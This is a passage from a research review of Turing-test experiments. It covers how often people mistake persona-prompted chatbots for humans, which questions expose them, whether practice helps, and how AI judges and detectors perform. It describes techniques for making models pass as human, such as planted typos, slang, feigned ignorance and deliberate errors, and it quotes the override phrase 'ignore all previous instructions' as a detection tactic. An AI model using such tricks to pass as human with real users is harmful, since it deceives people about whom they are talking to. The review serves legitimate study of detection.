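Rahimov and colleagues also compared their strict test with a simple one, in which people chatted for two minutes with a single partner. With the persona prompt, accuracy was 44% in the simple test and 71% in the strict one, a difference they credit to the strict test's better design. But every partner in the simple test was an AI, so the 44% may only reflect how ready people were to answer "AI". A fair comparison would use the same strong model in Jones and Bergen's test with and without a bonus.

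AI systems have done worse in other formats. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people and 19 AI agents into three-minute group chats of four. The people were 72% accurate overall, though half of the participants they picked as human were AIs. The agents ran on fairly small open models, so this is also weak evidence about the best systems. Speech is harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played people recordings of nine speech systems in conversation, and listeners judged the systems human only 7% to 31% of the time.

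### Humanlikeness and intelligence

Jones and Bergen largely accept the objection that the test doesn't measure intelligence directly. They call it a test of humanlikeness and say it may provide some evidence of intelligence, alongside other kinds of evidence. Their results make it hard to claim more. GPT-4o with the no-persona prompt did no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and solve math problems. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without making the model more capable.

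People can even identify a machine because it seems too intelligent. Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators said they recognized ChatGPT-4 because it answered more intelligently than the person did. Turing foresaw this problem and suggested that a machine would have to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid detection.

A harsher version of the objection is that the persona prompt wins through superficial tricks, such as slang and careless typing. Jones and Bergen respond that tricks alone can't beat a real person answering the same interrogator. This response is only partly convincing. A model that couldn't follow the conversation would lose however well it imitated a teenager's spelling, so the persona needs a capable model behind it. But once both witnesses can chat sensibly for five minutes, the interrogator may have little besides style to judge by, and a trick can then decide the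 game.

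## Which questions and cues expose a chatbot, and whether practice helps

Interrogators mostly cite style when they explain their verdicts. In the 2024 test of GPT-4, Jones and Bergen found that 43% of the stated reasons concerned language, such as spelling, grammar and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. But style is the easiest thing for a persona prompt to change. Some questions have been better at exposing chatbots, though not always the same ones in each study.

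### Rudeness, politeness and forbidden requests

"Human or Not" has by far the largest samples. Jannai and colleagues selected chats in which players behaved in particular ways and compared those players' success with the average. The last column below gives the accuracy those players would have had if they had faced equal numbers of bots and humans.

| What the player did | Bots caught | Humans recognized | Accuracy over equal numbers |
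|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60% | 73% | 66.5% |
| Was very polite | 52.2% | 80.9% | 66.6% |
| Talked about social media trends | 55.4% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 76.2% | 69.9% |
| Asked for things AI usually refuses | 64.9% | 74.8% | 69.9% |

Very polite players were no worse than others at telling bots from people, but they were readier to answer "human". They caught fewer bots than average and recognized more humans, and the two effects cancel out. Rude players did better with both kinds of partner, as did players who asked for offensive language or help with something illegal, but these players were only about three points better at telling bots from people.

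The forbidden requests probably worked because developers train models to refuse them, and a refusal or evasive answer can sound like a machine. Rudeness misled players, who associated bad manners with people and so caught vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time.

Personal questions were popular but didn't help. Players who asked about religion, opinions or relationships caught the bots about 60% of the time, the same as everyone else. Those who asked about geopolitical conflicts caught them 68% of the time, perhaps because the bots' prompts left out some of the relevant news, which a better prompt could include.

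### Why typos and slang mislead

In 26,000 chats where players remarked on spelling, they caught the bot only 54.7% of the time. Jannai and colleagues suspect that these players took a spelling mistake as proof that they were talking to a human. Ordinary chatbots rarely misspell anything, so that inference would usually be reasonable, but the developers had told some of these bots to make mistakes.

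A sign that someone is human is useful only if people show it more often than bots that are trying to pass as human. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment on a public website, looking for casual writing misled interrogators. They often mentioned slang and abbreviations when they mistook an AI for a human, but rarely when they correctly recognized a person.

Casual writing is not a reliable sign of a chatbot. In the 2024 test, people who judged their conversation partner to be an AI most often complained that the partner was forcing a persona, was too informal or lacked personality. They made these complaints about real humans as well as the GPT models.

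Typos can still help distinguish people from a model that hasn't been told to pass as human. Zhao and colleagues had people compare written answers rather than chat, and found that GPT-5's answers had fewer typos and denser punctuation than people's. Participants made little use of these differences. Many still treated a long answer as a sign of AI, which had worked well for GPT-4 but not for GPT-5.

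### How the useful questions changed

On the public website, interrogators were most accurate when they used a language other than English or tested the witness's humor or human experience. In 2024, accuracy was 78% in games with logic or math questions and 75% in games with questions about human experience, compared with about 60% overall. But in the three-party tests, Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experience or the weather were among the least useful.

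Jones and Bergen point out that models learn from a great deal of text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can easily imitate it. That is plausible, but it was also true of GPT-4, so it doesn't explain the change. Better models and prompts may partly explain it. The 2024 figures also come from few games, since only 13% of interrogators, or about 50 people, asked any question about knowledge or reasoning, and only some of those questions involved math or logic. A quarter of the interrogators were talking to ELIZA, which can't do arithmetic, so such questions may have seemed more effective than they were against GPT-4.

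Interrogators in the three-party tests were most accurate when they behaved oddly, such as by typing nonsense words or hitting random keys, or tried to override the model's instructions with messages like "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried either. They most often made small talk, which a persona prompt prepares the model for. They did so in 61% of games, compared with 36% in 2024 and 27% on the public website. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning.

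Interrogators in the Finnish test of ChatGPT 5.2 had no time limit, but they too concentrated on the person and the language. Segersven and Henttonen classified 41% of the exchanges as about selfhood, 33% as linguistic and 14% as technical probing. Only 8% drew on what they call situated knowledge. These categories are rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39% of the exchanges. The categories in the 2024 test are also rough, since the two people who sorted the reasons agreed on only about half of their labels.

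### The reasons behind correct verdicts

In the three-party tests, interrogators again most often cited language (27% of reasons) and the flow of the conversation (23%). Many said they just had a feeling. But their verdicts were most often right when they mentioned how directly a witness handled questions, or something the witness didn't know. One interrogator complained that a witness always answered with another question. Another chose a witness who had made an error, because that seemed more human.

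A model can be prompted to act ignorant, but it still has to identify what an ordinary person wouldn't know. On the public website, interrogators often cited a plausible backstory when they correctly identified a human, but not when they mistook an AI for a human.

### Good questions or good interrogators?

All these figures are correlations. Interrogators chose their own questions, and someone who thinks of typing "ignore all previous instructions" probably knows something about language models and might have done well with other questions too. The problem is even clearer in the 2024 test, where accuracy was 80% when interrogators accused the witness of being an AI. People usually make an accusation after becoming suspicious, so accusing the witness may not have helped interrogators identify it.

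The three-party tests also suggest that the choice of question was not the main reason the students did better than the Prolific workers. The students asked more logic and math questions, while the Prolific workers asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. But when both groups used the same strategy, the students were more accurate in every case except one.

Shared background might help interrogators expose a chatbot. The students could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or where people ate lunch on campus. This may have helped, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games. The students and the other participants also differed in age and in how the researchers paid them, so comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of a shared campus. To find out whether a question works, researchers would have to assign questions to interrogators at random, which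 Jones and Bergen suggested in 2024.

### Knowledge and practice

On the public website, people who said they knew more about language models were more accurate. Most of the difference was between those with no knowledge and those with at least some. Accuracy also rose with the number of games a person had played.

Part of that rise could come from experienced players meeting Dragon, the strongest bot, less often than beginners did. But the published counts also show improvement after the first game when each witness is considered separately. Interrogators recognized humans in 63% of first games and about 68% of later ones. Dragon's pass rate fell from 51% to about 43%, and the rate for November, a weaker GPT-4 prompt, fell from 43% to about 28%. A growing habit of answering "AI" can't explain the improvement, because it would have made interrogators worse at recognizing humans.

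Average accuracy can be higher in later games even if nobody learned, because weaker players may quit sooner. Suppose half of the players are right 75% of the time and the other half 55%. They average 65% in their first games, but if the weaker half then quit, the average rises to 75%. On the website, 47% of people played only once and just 12% played four or more games, so this kind of self-selection could easily have affected the results. Jones and Bergen's statistical model allowed for differences between players, but it is hard to separate talent from learning with so few games per person.

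Self-selection could also explain the effect of knowledge. The players were volunteers from social media, and those who knew about language models may have been keener and tried harder. Among people who take part for money or course credit, knowledge and effort need not go together. The later studies found no consistent effect of knowledge:

- In the 2024 test, Jones and Bergen had predicted that people who knew more about language models would do better, and they did not. Older people did worse.
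- In the five-minute three-party tests, neither knowledge nor frequent use of chatbots predicted accuracy in either group. The number of games played was related to accuracy among the Prolific workers but not among the students.
- In the fifteen-minute test, knowledge, chatbot use, age and education all made no significant difference.

These results are stronger evidence that knowledge doesn't help than that practice doesn't help. In 2024 each person played only once. The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that each interrogator in the five-minute three-party tests played four games but received no feedback after any round, which made it hard to learn from mistakes. The public website, by contrast, revealed the witness's identity after every game.

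Zhao and colleagues found one sign that exposure helps. Frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer and relied less on length, but they had no such advantage when asked to pick out the human's answer.

### Two days at a summer camp

Some middle-school students improved with practice. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had students at a summer camp play a group game called DoppelBot on two days. Three students chatted anonymously with three bots, each of which posed as one of the students and copied that student's writing style. After each 100-second round, everyone voted for a player they thought was a bot. On the second day, the students also filled in worksheets about their slang and interests, which the researchers used to make the bots more convincing.

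The share of votes that went to bots rose from 79.3% on the first day to 86.7% on the second (p = 0.10). The effect was somewhat clearer in a regression on the 215 votes. Two researchers who read the transcripts were about 92% accurate on both days, so the bots probably hadn't become easier to spot.

The students also changed their methods. On the first day, some of them voted out classmates whose spelling and grammar were too good. On the second day, the students sent less random chatter, and the share of messages that used information the bots couldn't know, such as the color of the wall in the room, rose from 3% to 15%.

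These percentages can't be compared with those from a Turing test. Three of the five other players were bots, so a random vote in the first round would be right 60% of the time, and students could easily recognize the bot that was pretending to be them. The bots ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and wrote messages almost four times as long as the students'. There was no control group. The share of messages that coordinated votes doubled to 24%, so a few good detectives may have influenced how the others voted, and some of the improvement may have come from learning the game.

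The study is encouraging, but it can't show that practice would help adults identify GPT-5. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to training and then tested them in live chats. Jones and Bergen list practice with feedback as a topic for future work.

### Judging from the transcript

Rathi and colleagues found little sign that interrogators have a large advantage over people who only read the conversation afterwards, even though interrogators can follow up on a suspicious answer. Students who read transcripts were 60% accurate, compared with 64% for the students who had held the conversations, and the difference was not significant. The readers did not improve over 50 transcripts, but they too got no feedback.

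Either the interrogators didn't know what to ask, or they did and GPT-4o's answers rarely showed that it was a chatbot. Readers agreed with the original interrogator's verdict 68% of the time, compared with 55% in an earlier study where the readers came from a different population. People with similar backgrounds may share ideas about what a person sounds like, even when those ideas are wrong.

GPT-4o judged the same transcripts correctly only 49% of the time, because it called 81% of the witnesses human. Newer systems are much better. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute three-party tests and asked which witness was human. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time and GPT-5.5 76%, while the people who had asked the questions were right 55% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how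 predictable text is to a language model, reached 89%.

The persona prompt made the language models less accurate too. Claude Opus 4.6 was 96% accurate when the AI witness had no persona and 59% when it had one. Human interrogators' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. The persona hardly affected GPTZero, but GPTZero was only 59% accurate with ELIZA, which the two language models always identified. GPTZero seems to detect text from language models rather than from machines in general.

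GPTZero was right 89% of the time when choosing between two witnesses, but 77% of the time when classifying one at a time, which is the task facing someone with a single suspicious chat partner. Hager and colleagues also note that the judges, which were newer than the witnesses, may have seen similar output in training. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-5 was much better than people at spotting its own answers, but sometimes misdescribed its method. For example, it cited detail as a sign of AI, although it treated detail as a sign of a human when making its choices.

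### People who are not looking for a bot

The interrogators in all these chat experiments knew that they might be talking to a machine, and their task was to find out. Jones and Bergen therefore described their 2024 results as a likely lower bound on how often AI could deceive people who suspect nothing. Hager and colleagues add that interrogators' hostile questions may leave more clues in a transcript than an ordinary chat would. The methods associated with high accuracy, such as insulting the other party or sending nonsense, are also awkward to use in daily life.

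People sometimes notice a chatbot without being warned. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people on video calls with an AI without telling them, and 80.5% later said they had realized within ten seconds. But they mostly cited odd movements, facial expressions and the voice, which a text chat doesn't have. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a text experiment on political persuasion in which 98% of people who saw no AI label still said afterwards that they had talked to a chatbot. A chatbot that argues about policy is probably easier to identify than one told to chat like an introverted 19-year-old. The question itself may also have prompted the answer.

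If people were more suspicious, they would catch more bots but also reject more humans. In "Human or Not", very polite people had more trouble than average convincing their partners that they were human. The share of accusations that are false depends on how common bots are. Suppose one stranger in twenty is a bot, and people judge everyone as the interrogators did in 2024, when they caught GPT-4 46% of the time and took 33% of real people for machines. In 1,000 chats they would catch 23 of the 50 bots and wrongly accuse about 310 of the 950 humans, so more than nine in ten accusations would be false. People who aren't looking for bots would accuse far fewer humans, but they would probably also miss more bots.
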